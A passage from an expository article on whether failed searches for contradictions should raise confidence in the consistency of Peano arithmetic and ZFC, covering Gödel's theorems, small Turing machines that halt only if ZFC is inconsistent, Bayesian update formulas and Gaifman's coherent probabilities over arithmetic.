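# Whether failed searches for contradictions can raise confidence in a formal system

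## Consistency, proof and what a failed search is

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any claimed proof. Mathematicians use formal systems to make precise what they assume and what follows from it. A system is useful for this only if it is consistent, meaning that no derivation from its axioms, however long, ends in a contradiction. For the systems that matter most, no proof of consistency would satisfy someone who seriously doubted them. People trust these systems partly because generations of mathematicians have worked with them and nobody has found a contradiction. Whether that record counts as evidence is a question of both logic and probability.

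### Formal systems and proofs

A proof in a formal system is a finite list of formulas. Each formula either is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the system's rules, and the last formula is the theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, there must be a mechanical method for recognising axioms and correct uses of the rules. Checking a proof therefore only requires following that method, even if finding the proof takes a great deal of insight.

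Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, .... It has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and a few axioms governing them. Most of its strength comes from induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula in its language can express. It therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check whether any given formula is one of them.

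Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is far stronger. It deals with sets, including infinite ones, and almost all of mathematics can be stated and proved in it. Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that most mathematicians, if pressed, name ZFC as their foundation, and that most could not state its axioms precisely.

A contradiction in either system would make the whole system useless, because by the ordinary rules of logic every sentence, including 0 = 1, follows from a contradiction. A system of arithmetic is therefore consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1.

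Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A system is sound if all its theorems are true, which for PA means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound system is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false and so cannot be one of its theorems. A consistent system can still be unsound, as an example below shows.

### A claim about every number

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a way of coding formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a machine can pass from a proof to its code and back. "The number x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, and for any given x a machine can check it. The consistency of a system T becomes the sentence Con(T):

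*For every number x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T.*

A single number that codes a proof of a contradiction in T refutes Con(T), and anyone can verify the refutation, but checking finitely many numbers without finding such a proof does not prove Con(T). Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form.

Consistency also has a bounded version, Con_n(T), which states that no proof of a contradiction from T has n or fewer symbols. Con(T) amounts to Con_n(T) for every n, and *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) writes it this way. Each Con_n(T) concerns only finitely many strings. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that a very weak theory can establish Con_n(T), if it is true, by checking every candidate proof in turn, but that the number of candidates grows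 exponentially with n. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. A machine that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have finished the strings of 20 symbols but not quite those of 21. A program that generated only correct proofs would get further, but it would face the same kind of growth.

A short proof of Con_n(T) could replace the long search, and Pudlák (2016) reviews what logicians know about such proofs in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T itself has proofs of Con_n(T) whose length grows only polynomially in n, and it does. But a proof in T is of little use to someone who doubts T. The doubter wants a proof in a weaker system, and Pudlák conjectures that sufficiently weaker systems have no polynomial-length proofs of Con_n(T). Proving this conjecture must be extremely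 hard, since it would imply that P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture in complexity theory when Pudlák wrote. Chow points out that if the conjecture is right, any proof one could show the doubter would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

Even a bounded claim may be impossible to check. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) discusses the "Googolplex consistency" of PA, a bounded claim about proofs far longer than any machine could list. According to the paper, finitists, who distrust reasoning about infinite totalities, have to doubt even this claim unless they accept one of the special principles that logicians have used to prove PA consistent.

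### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a formal system T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T). PA and ZFC both contain enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 3* derives the theorem from computer programs. In a shortened version of the argument, a program searches all the proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof of the sentence "this program never halts". If it finds one and halts, T can verify the finite run step by step, so T proves that the program halts. But T also proves that it never halts, so T is inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, the program never halts. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T. If T also proved Con(T), it would therefore prove that the program never halts. The program would eventually find that proof and halt, so T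 would be inconsistent.

The theorem does not prevent a consistency proof in some other system. ZFC proves Con(PA) quite easily. One constructs the set of natural numbers, checks that it satisfies every axiom of PA, and observes that nothing can satisfy a contradiction. By the normal standards of mathematics this settles the matter, as Chow insists. But anyone who wanted reassurance about PA now has to trust ZFC, because an inconsistent ZFC would prove Con(PA) whether or not PA was consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency either. Adding axioms for very large infinite sets makes it possible to prove Con(ZFC), but then the same question arises about the enlarged system. Aaronson describes the endless sequence that starts with a system F and continues with F plus Con(F).

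The other system need not be stronger than PA in every respect. Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof from the 1930s rests on assumptions that are neither weaker nor stronger overall than PA. Chow observes that, even without Gödel's work, it is obvious that any consistency proof assumes something and that a sceptic can always ask for a proof of that assumption.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. For each number n, PA proves that n codes no contradiction. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any n and produces such a proof, and he proves in PA that the procedure always succeeds. He holds that this is consistency as the mathematician David Hilbert understood it, and that PA proves it.

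This matters less to the question of evidence than one might expect. Artemov grants that a worthless procedure passes the same formal test. It checks whether n codes a contradiction and, if so, uses that contradiction to derive the desired conclusion. The serious procedure differs because it is backed by an informal argument that the axioms in any given proof are true and that the rules preserve truth. Someone who doubts PA would probably not accept that argument.

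### A consistent system that proves a falsehood

PA can prove every instance of its consistency without proving Con(PA) because its axioms are true of more than the ordinary numbers. A nonstandard model is a structure that satisfies all the axioms of PA but has extra elements larger than every ordinary number. The ordinary numbers start at 0 and continue without end in one direction. Each extra element has a neighbour on both sides, so the extra elements form rows that are endless in both directions. Such models exist because PA stays consistent when we add a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and for any finite set of them, some ordinary number is large enough to serve as c. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent system has a model.

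Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom produces what Aaronson calls a "self-hating theory". If PA is consistent, so is this theory, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. If PA is consistent, a program that lists the proofs of PA in order and halts when it reaches a proof of 0 = 1 will run forever. Yet the new theory proves that the program halts, because that is what the added axiom means.

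The theory proves that the program halts at some step, and for each ordinary number n it also proves that the program has not halted by step n. These theorems do not contradict each other, because in a model of the theory the program halts at one of the extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers.

This theory is consistent, so a search for contradictions in it would never succeed, even though it has a false theorem. A failed search is therefore at most evidence of consistency, and soundness needs further support. Consistency does guarantee that some theorems are true. Suppose a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves that a particular program never halts. Then the program never halts, because if it halted, the system could also prove that it halts by working through the finite run, and would be inconsistent. The same holds for any theorem of the form "no number has this checkable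 property", but not for theorems of the form "some number has this checkable property". Logicians call a system 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the second form.

### Three kinds of failed search

A failed search is any attempt that could have found a contradiction but did not. Failed searches differ greatly in what they establish, so it helps to describe each by its miss probability, the probability that it finds nothing even though a contradiction exists.

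The most thorough method is to list all proofs up to some length n. If the program works correctly and finds no contradiction, this proves Con_n(T), the statement that no proof in T of length n or less ends in a contradiction. The search does not cover longer proofs, and n has to be small because the number of proofs grows exponentially with length.

People and machines can also search deliberately where a contradiction seems likely. Nelson's *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015) records an attempt on which he had spent twenty-five years. Such a search can deal with proofs much too long to reach by listing. If it fails, however, it establishes no theorem, not even Con_n(T) for a modest n. Nobody can calculate its miss probability, because that depends on where a contradiction would lie if there were one.

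Long ordinary use can also serve as a search for contradictions. Mathematicians prove theorems for other reasons, but an inconsistency might show up as two accepted results that conflict. In *The Mathematician Part 2*, von Neumann (1947) recalled that after Gödel dashed the main hope of justifying classical mathematics, most mathematicians decided to use it anyway. It gave elegant and useful results, and he judged its foundation at least as sound as that of the existence of the electron. That puts trust in mathematics on much the same footing as trust in physics. But he also noted that the contradictions in early set theory lay outside its central and useful part. Ordinary use rarely involves such parts, so it could continue for a long time without meeting a contradiction there.

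### Credence in a mathematical fact

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A failed search is evidence of consistency if it ought to raise a person's credence that the system is consistent. Standard probability theory has trouble with this kind of evidence, even though it seems like a routine case.

The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A theorem follows from anything, so it must have probability 1, and a sentence that contradicts a theorem must have probability 0. Credences are called coherent when they give every theorem probability 1 and add up properly over incompatible sentences. If Con_n(PA) is true for n equal to a million, it is a theorem even of very weak arithmetic, because a finite check proves it. A coherent reasoner would give it probability 1 before anyone ran the check, and so would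 learn nothing from the search. Real people are not coherent in this sense. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that every student of mathematics has felt uncertain about well-supported conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. Standard probability theory does not allow that uncertainty about anything that follows from the axioms.

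If PA is sound, it proves neither Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, nor its negation. A coherent reasoner can therefore have a credence in Con(PA) between 0 and 1, though there is an argument from nonstandard models that such a reasoner would still learn nothing from a search for contradictions.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two more difficulties. First, no computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so no actual machine could be fully coherent. Second, the usual Bayesian way of testing hypotheses requires knowing how probable each hypothesis makes each observation. The hypothesis "PA is inconsistent" alone does not determine how probable it is that a contradiction turns up within a million symbols or twenty-five years of work, so anyone weighing a failed search has to get the probability of missing a contradiction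 from somewhere else.

When a search for a contradiction in a formal system fails, should a reasoner who cannot check every proof become more confident that the system is consistent, and if so, by how much?

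## A program that halts only if set theory is inconsistent

The simplest search for a contradiction is a program that lists the proofs of a system and stops if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. Computer scientists have built such programs for ZFC as Turing machines, a simple standard model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of squares, each holding one of two symbols, and is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A machine with k states therefore has 2k rules, any of which can make it halt. The machines described here all start on a blank tape.

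### The machines and the systems they test

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. The machine tests a statement about graphs, due to Harvey Friedman, that is equivalent to the consistency of a set theory stronger than ZFC. They chose this over listing proofs in ZFC because they expected a program that handled the axioms and the rules of logic to need far more states. If ZFC is inconsistent, Friedman's statement is false and the machine halts. But the machine would also halt if only the stronger theory were inconsistent, so its halting would not show that ZFC is inconsistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* identifies the stronger theory as SRP, which has the strength of ZFC with added axioms for very large infinite sets, and notes that Friedman has not published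 a proof of the equivalence.

Stefan O'Rear soon showed that the direct method takes fewer states. In *Three announcements*, Aaronson relayed O'Rear's report of a 1,919-state machine that searches for contradictions in ZFC itself, and O'Rear reduced the count to 748 in the same month. Strictly speaking, as Ligocki and House explain, O'Rear's machine and the ones derived from it search a weaker system, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) with the axiom of regularity also removed. Regularity rules out, among other things, sets that are members of themselves.

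Searching the weaker system is enough because any contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one there. To restore regularity, one reinterprets every sentence as being only about sets built up in stages from the empty set. The weaker system proves each axiom of ZF under this reinterpretation, so any ZF proof of a contradiction can be turned into a proof of a contradiction in the weaker system. A similar translation into a more restricted collection of sets handles the axiom of choice. The translated contradiction may be longer than the original, so the length of the shortest contradiction depends on which version of the system a machine searches.

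Progress was slow until October 2026, when the record fell from 432 states to 215 in ten days. AI models helped find or verify most of the new machines. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, describes how the 230-state machine works. It searches for a contradiction in a theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is, and that seems to need only one axiom schema, a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms. The 215-state machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 430 rules in its table and is the smallest in BusyBeaverWiki's list for ZF, and hence for ZFC.

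| States | Date | Builder | System whose inconsistency makes the machine halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | SRP, stronger than ZFC |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | ZF without regularity, equivalent to ZFC |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | ZF without regularity, equivalent to ZFC |
| 372 | February 2026 | Matthew House | A small set theory that can express PA |
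| 493 | February 2026 | Matthew House | ZFC with "arbitrarily large subtle cardinals", stronger than ZFC |
| 215 | October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | ZF, equivalent to ZFC |

A later post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an announcement of a smaller machine, with 192 states, that halts exactly if New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is an alternative set theory, much weaker than ZFC in the sense that ZFC can prove it consistent. ZFC can therefore prove that the 192-state machine runs forever, but it cannot prove this of the 215-state machine unless ZFC is inconsistent.

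A machine meant to search for contradictions might also run forever because of a mistake in its table. Ligocki described the results down to 432 states as technical enough to be vulnerable to minor bugs, and knew of no attempt to verify them formally. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states come with proofs in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

### The update after a failed run

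Suppose someone runs a machine of this kind for a while and it does not halt. Let p be their prior credence that the system is consistent, and let m be the run's miss probability.

The run can fail to find a contradiction in two ways. The system may be consistent, which has probability p, and then a correct search is certain to find nothing. Or the system may be inconsistent and the search may miss the contradiction, which has probability (1 − p)m. The total probability of finding nothing is p + (1 − p)m. By Bayes' rule, the new credence in consistency is the part of this total that comes from the system being consistent:

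*new credence = p / (p + (1 − p)m)*

If p = 0.9 and the search had an even chance of finding any contradiction, then m = 0.5 and the new credence is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. If the search had only a one per cent chance, then m = 0.99 and the new credence is 0.9/0.999, or about 0.901. Equivalently, a failed search multiplies the odds in favour of consistency by 1/m, so odds of 9 to 1 rise to 18 to 1 when m = 0.5 and to about 9.1 to 1 when m = 0.99.

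Since m is at most 1, a failed search can never lower the credence, and it raises the credence whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1 and the search had some chance of finding a contradiction. This settles whether a person who reasons this way should become more confident, but gives very little indication of how much. The calculation also assumes that, before the run, the person is uncertain whether a short contradiction exists. A coherent reasoner would have no such uncertainty, because they would already be certain of every theorem.

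Mistakes in the searching program limit how far the credence can rise. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that the program has a bug that makes it miss every contradiction. Then m cannot fall below 0.01 however long the program runs, and a credence that starts at 0.9 cannot rise above 0.9/0.901, or about 0.9989. Beyond a certain point, checking the program does more to raise the credence than running it longer, so the Rocq proofs matter here too.

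Running the same program again adds no evidence, and running it for longer adds only the chance of finding a contradiction in the additional steps. The two runs are not independent, so one cannot multiply their probabilities of missing a contradiction.

### How long the shortest contradiction might be

For a search that covers every proof of up to n symbols, m can be written as m(n), the probability that the shortest contradiction, if there is one, has more than n symbols. How much we learn from the search depends entirely on how fast m(n) falls as n grows.

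Suppose first that m(n) halves with every million symbols. After a million symbols, m is 0.5 and the credence has risen from 0.9 to 0.947. After ten million symbols, m is less than 0.001 and the credence is 0.9999. After 10¹² symbols, the remaining doubt has more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

Suppose instead that m(n) = 1/(1 + log₁₀ n), which also falls towards zero, but very slowly. At n = 10¹² it is 1/13, and the credence is about 0.9915. At n = 10²⁴ it is 1/25, and the credence is about 0.9956. Making the maximum proof length a trillion times longer has roughly halved the doubt. To reduce the doubt to one in a thousand, the search would have to cover all proofs of up to 10¹¹⁰ symbols, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

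The slow curve gives a higher credence at a million symbols, 0.984 against 0.947 for the other curve. So for someone who has searched that far, which assumption gives more reason for doubt depends on how much further the search will go.

No exhaustive search comes near these lengths. Even a fast machine that had been checking strings since the Big Bang would only have reached about 20 symbols, and the simplest axiom of set theory already takes about that many in basic notation. Nobody thinks a contradiction in ZFC could be that short, so m is practically 1 and the credence stays where it was. The 215-state machine doesn't help, because its builders wanted few states and had no reason to make it fast. Running it would give almost no evidence about whether ZFC is consistent. Any meaningful evidence has to come from searches that go much further by being selective, or from a proof that covers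 many cases at once.

No computable function gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest contradiction in an inconsistent system, based on the length of the system's description. If there were such a function B, every inconsistent system whose description has k symbols would contain a contradiction of at most B(k) symbols, and a finite search would settle the consistency of any system.

For any program P, we can build a formal system by adding the axiom "P never halts" to a weak arithmetic whose axioms are true of the natural numbers and which can verify finite computations. This system is inconsistent exactly when P halts. If P halts, the arithmetic can prove it by following the run step by step, which contradicts the added axiom. If P never halts, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. With the function B, we could therefore decide whether P halts by computing B for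 this system and checking all proofs up to that length. But Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The same obstacle appears in the running times of Turing machines. The busy beaver function BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any halting k-state machine takes. It grows faster than any computable function because, as Yedidia and Aaronson explain, a computable upper limit would again let us solve the halting problem. BB(4) is 107 and BB(5) is 47,176,870. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, one six-state machine halts only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. So even a machine with few states can run for an extremely long time before halting.

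If the 215-state machine ever halts, it halts within BB(215) steps, so seeing it run for longer than that would prove ZFC consistent. But if ZFC is consistent and sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(215), because it could then prove its own consistency.

This result is about all systems taken together. If ZFC is inconsistent, its shortest contradiction has a definite length, which might be quite short. The theorem rules out a general rule that gives this length for every system, so a reasoner has to base m(n) on something other than the system's size. The most obvious source is the few systems in which mathematicians did find contradictions.

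### What "most programs stop quickly" means

One theorem seems to offer a way around this problem. Calude and Stay prove in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that for every k one can compute a time T such that an N-bit program still running at time T has a probability of less than 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. If this held for the programs that search for contradictions, it would give an upper limit on m.

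The theorem depends on an assumption about time, which Calude and Stay call their working hypothesis. They treat all programs of N bits as equally likely, assume a computable probability distribution over running times, and choose the program and the time independently. The distribution has to converge effectively, which means that one can compute a time beyond which the remaining probability is as small as one likes. The proof picks T large enough that the total probability of all times from T onwards is less than 2⁻ᵏ, so the limit comes directly from the assumed distribution.

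Their example shows how much the result depends on the choice of distribution. It uses one in which the probability of halting at time i is at most a constant times 2⁻ⁱ. The probability that a program will still halt is then below 2⁻ᵏ after k steps plus a constant. But the assumed halting times need not resemble the times that programs really take. One five-state Turing machine halts after 47,176,870 steps, a time to which the distribution gives almost no probability.

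A similar result cannot be proved by counting programs alone, with no assumption about time. Suppose a method computed, for every k, a length N of at least k and a time T such that fewer than a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all N-bit programs halt after time T. In a programming language that ignores anything written after the end of a program, any k-bit program can be padded to N bits, and its padded copies make up a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all N-bit programs. If the original program is still running after T steps, it will never halt, because otherwise all its copies would also halt after time T, and they make up too large a fraction for that. The method would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

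Calude and Stay also prove a result that assumes no probability distribution over running times. They call a time algorithmically random if it has no description much shorter than its binary digits. For a fixed universal machine, there is a constant c such that a program of N bits (N at least 2) that has not halted by time 2^(2N+2c+1) cannot halt at any later algorithmically random time. Since most large numbers are algorithmically random, the times at which the program could still halt become sparse. Once it has run for longer than both that threshold and 2^(2+5·2ᵏ), those times make up a fraction of less than 2⁻ᵏ.

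A sparse set can still contain enormous numbers, as the powers of ten do: they become ever sparser, but there is no largest one. A program halts at most once, so learning that its halting time would have to come from a sparse set does not show that it is unlikely to halt, unless one thinks all times up to some limit are equally likely. Large numbers with short definitions, such as 10↑↑10, are also the times one would worry about, because a short program might well run for exactly that long.

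Calude and Stay are more hopeful about conjectures that a single counterexample would refute, a class that includes Con(ZFC). They suggest that if the corresponding program ran past the threshold without halting, this would be good evidence for the conjecture, but they raise two difficulties. The answer depends on the universal machine, which someone could rig to make the threshold tiny. The threshold also grows exponentially with the length of the program, which makes the computation infeasible for programs of more than about 100 bits. Written out as a plain table, the 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits, so its threshold in steps has more than 2,400 digits.

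By the theorem, anyone whose expectations about the length of a contradiction follow a computable distribution can work out how long a failed search must be to reach a given confidence. That length may be impractical. The slow curve above, 1/(1 + log₁₀ n), is computable, but it falls below 2⁻²⁰ only when n exceeds 10^1,048,575. Some reasonable expectations are not computable. If a person reserves a little probability for every length that has a short definition, m(n) falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

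### A small system with an enormous contradiction

The uncomputability proof shows that in some inconsistent systems even the shortest contradiction is very long, but it does not identify a particular system of this kind. A theorem about the length of consistency proofs lets us write one down.

The theorem concerns proofs of Con_n(T), the bounded version of consistency, in T itself. Friedman proved a lower bound on their length, and Pudlák states it for every consistent theory T that contains a certain weak arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise in polynomial time:

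*There is a number ε > 0, depending on T, such that every proof of Con_n(T) in T has length at least n^ε.*

A later result improves the bound to the order of n/log² n, not far short of n, if the logic has a rule for naming an object after proving that it exists.

The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument, which uses a sentence δ that expresses "I have no proof in T of length n or less". If δ had such a proof, checking that proof in T would refute δ, so T would be inconsistent. Since T is consistent, δ is true and any proof of it in T is longer than n. T also has a short proof that δ follows from the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction up to some length polynomial in n. A very short proof of that statement would therefore give a proof of δ of length n or less, which is impossible.

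Now take PA and add one axiom:

*PA proves a contradiction in at most N symbols, where N = Ack(10,10).*

Ack is the Ackermann function, defined by three equations: Ack(0, n) = n + 1, Ack(m + 1, 0) = Ack(m, 1) and Ack(m + 1, n + 1) = Ack(m, Ack(m + 1, n)). Its values grow so fast that Ack(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits, and no ordinary notation with powers can express Ack(10, 10). The new axiom is still short because the function's definition is short. We call the whole system S.

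S is inconsistent whether or not PA is. If PA is inconsistent, so is S, because S contains all the axioms of PA. If PA is consistent, then Con_N(PA) is true. Con_N(PA) is a claim about finitely many strings, so PA can prove it case by case. S can therefore prove it too, which contradicts the new axiom.

If PA is consistent, however, nobody will ever write down a contradiction in S. One can rearrange any contradiction in S into a proof in PA that the new axiom is false, with only a polynomial increase in length. This would prove Con_N(PA), so by Friedman's bound the proof has at least N^ε symbols. (Pudlák's version writes n in binary, which is impossible for a number of this size, but the argument works equally well with a short definition of N.) Even if ε were one divided by a googol, N^ε would be far more symbols than a computer could store.

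S differs from the "self-hating" theory only in limiting the length of PA's supposed contradiction. The self-hating theory is consistent if PA is, but S is inconsistent. Every search for a contradiction that anyone could carry out would fail for both systems, so failed searches alone cannot distinguish them.

Yet it took one paragraph to show that S is inconsistent, by reasoning about S from outside to prove that a derivation of 0 = 1 exists, without producing the derivation. Anyone who looks at the axioms as well as the search results would therefore give S no credence, which makes S a weaker warning about PA and ZFC. The contradiction in S is so long because someone deliberately added a false statement about an enormous number, and the trick is easy to spot. The usual axioms of PA and ZFC contain nothing of the kind, and mathematicians have studied them from outside for about a century.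 This is a reason to expect that a contradiction in them, if there is one, would be easier to find than the one in S. It does not give a value for m, because nobody has shown that a system's shortest contradiction is long only when the system contains a trick that people can see through. A logical inductor, a computable process for assigning probabilities to sentences, learns in the long run to disbelieve inconsistent systems, but a person with one system and limited time to search cannot rely on that.

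*Proving Peano Arithmetic Partially Consistent?*, a draft blog post, asks whether knowing that PA has no contradiction of up to 1,000,000 bits would help anyone believe in it. Such a result would cover every proof that most people will ever write or read, so it would provide nearly everything needed by someone who only wants a tool that will not break in use. But its value to someone who wants to know whether PA is consistent depends on m(1,000,000), and S would pass the same test.

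## Why a failed search changes nothing for a coherent probability over arithmetic

A failed search for a contradiction in PA doesn't change a coherent reasoner's confidence that PA is consistent. Either they were already certain of it, or they assign probability 1 to the search finding nothing even if PA is inconsistent. If p is their prior confidence in consistency and m is this probability of a miss, their new confidence is p / (p + (1 − p)m), which equals p when m = 1, whether the search covers a hundred symbols or 10¹¹⁰. This result follows from a theory of probability for mathematical sentences that the logician Haim Gaifman began in the 1960s.

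### Probabilities on sentences

*Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, rather than to sets of outcomes as probability theory usually does. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already done this for a small language with names and simple properties but no way to express "all" or "some". According to *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982), Gaifman's innovation was to use a full first-order language, the kind in which logicians write PA, and to drop Carnap's restrictive assumption that the probabilities are symmetric.

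Let P be a function that gives every sentence of arithmetic a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent over PA if it meets two conditions:

*(1) If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.*

*(2) If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).*

Since "φ or not φ" is a theorem, P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ). It also follows that if PA proves that φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. If PA were inconsistent, no function could meet both conditions, because every sentence and its negation would need probability 1. The rest of the argument assumes that PA is sound, and therefore consistent.

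Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes coherent probabilities in terms of randomly chosen models. P is coherent over PA exactly when there is some way to choose a model of PA at random such that P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in the chosen model. A coherent reasoner knows everything that holds in all models of PA and is uncertain only about which model is the real system of natural numbers.

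The Gaifman condition is a further requirement, about general claims:

*P(for all x, F(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).*

Under this condition, the probability that all numbers have a property equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. An equivalent version covers claims that some number has a property. Coherence alone guarantees only that the probability of the general claim is no greater than this limit, because the general claim implies each of its instances.

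If they were unequal, the difference would be the probability that 0, 1, 2 and so on all have the property but "all numbers have it" is false. This is impossible if 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers. In a nonstandard model, however, the exception can be one of the extra elements, which come after every ordinary number.

### How instances normally support a general claim

For ordinary empirical claims, the Gaifman condition gives sensible results. Suppose an endless supply of balls is either all red, with probability 0.5, or a mixture in which each ball has an independent even chance of being red. After ten red balls, the probability that all are red is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/1024), or about 0.999. In general, since a universal claim implies its instances,

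*P(all | the first n) = P(all) / P(the first n).*

Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards P(all) as n grows. The ratio therefore rises towards 1 if P(all) is not zero.

Gaifman and Snir proved a much more general theorem of this kind. Their language contains arithmetic together with "empirical" symbols, which might express that the nth toss of a coin lands heads. Suppose someone learns whether each of a series of sentences is true, and these sentences are enough to tell any two possible worlds apart. Then, with probability 1, their credence in any hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

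However, the theorem does not help with a claim like Con(PA). All the possible worlds in Gaifman and Snir's system contain the same ordinary numbers and differ only in their empirical facts. Every purely arithmetical sentence therefore has probability 1 or 0 from the start, and no evidence can change that.

### Two ways of learning nothing

Perhaps a reasoner could avoid this by not assuming that every world contains exactly the ordinary numbers. Coherence over PA does not require this assumption, but it leads to a dilemma.

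If PA is consistent, it proves every Con_n(PA) by a finite check, so a coherent P gives each of these sentences probability 1 before anyone searches.

Suppose first that P satisfies the Gaifman condition. For each ordinary number, PA proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so the first n cases of Con(PA) together have probability 1 for every n. P(Con(PA)) is the limit of these probabilities, so it is also 1, and the reasoner was certain of PA's consistency before any search.

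Now suppose that P does not satisfy it. Let M be a nonstandard model of PA in which Con(PA) is false; such a model exists by Gödel's second theorem. Put a weight of 0.7 on the ordinary numbers and 0.3 on M, and let P(φ) be the total weight of the structures in which φ is true. This P is coherent, and P(Con(PA)) = 0.7. The "proof" of 0 = 1 in M has a nonstandard length, so nobody could ever write it down. Every Con_n(PA) is true in M as well as in the ordinary numbers, so after a failed search through all proofs of up to n symbols,

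*P(Con(PA) | Con_n(PA)) = P(Con(PA)) / P(Con_n(PA)) = 0.7 / 1 = 0.7.*

The formula is the same as for the red balls, but here the denominator is 1 from the start. All of the reasoner's doubt is about contradictions that no search could find, so a failed search does not change that doubt.

Such a P also satisfies countable additivity, the usual rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. In the example, a randomly chosen model satisfies all of Con_1(PA), Con_2(PA) and so on with probability 1. It satisfies Con(PA) with probability only 0.7, because in M, Con(PA) also covers the extra elements.

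The dilemma also applies to searches that do not go through all proofs in order. A coherent reasoner could have been quite unsure what Nelson would write during his search for a contradiction in arithmetic, but would have been certain that he would fail. This is because PA proves, for each string of symbols, that it is not a PA proof of 0 = 1, and only finitely many strings are short enough for a person to write.

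Replacing PA in condition (1) with a very weak arithmetic leads to the same dilemma, as long as the weak arithmetic can verify finite computations. Someone who doubts PA may want this replacement to avoid giving all of PA's theorems probability 1. If PA is consistent, the weak arithmetic still proves every Con_n(PA). If PA is inconsistent, the weak arithmetic can verify a proof of 0 = 1, so the reasoner gives Con(PA) probability 0 before the search begins. Similarly, if the 215-state machine that tests ZFC is still running after a trillion steps, the weak arithmetic proves this, and a coherent reasoner knew it beforehand.

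A coherent reasoner can still change their mind about Con(PA) by other means. Yuan points out that someone who comes to accept Con(PA) will exclude all the models in which it is false. In the example, this would raise its probability from 0.7 to 1. But the reasoner would need a reason to accept Con(PA) in full, and the bounded statements that searches establish do not give one.

### The Gaifman condition turns probability into truth

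The certainty about Con(PA) is one case of a general theorem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that the Gaifman condition leaves a coherent reasoner no uncertainty about arithmetic at all:

*If P is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then P(φ) = 1 for every arithmetical sentence φ that is true of the ordinary numbers, and P(φ) = 0 for every one that is false of them.*

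The proof starts with sentences that a finite check can settle, such as "no number below a million codes a proof of 0 = 1". PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence alone gives them probabilities 1 and 0 respectively.

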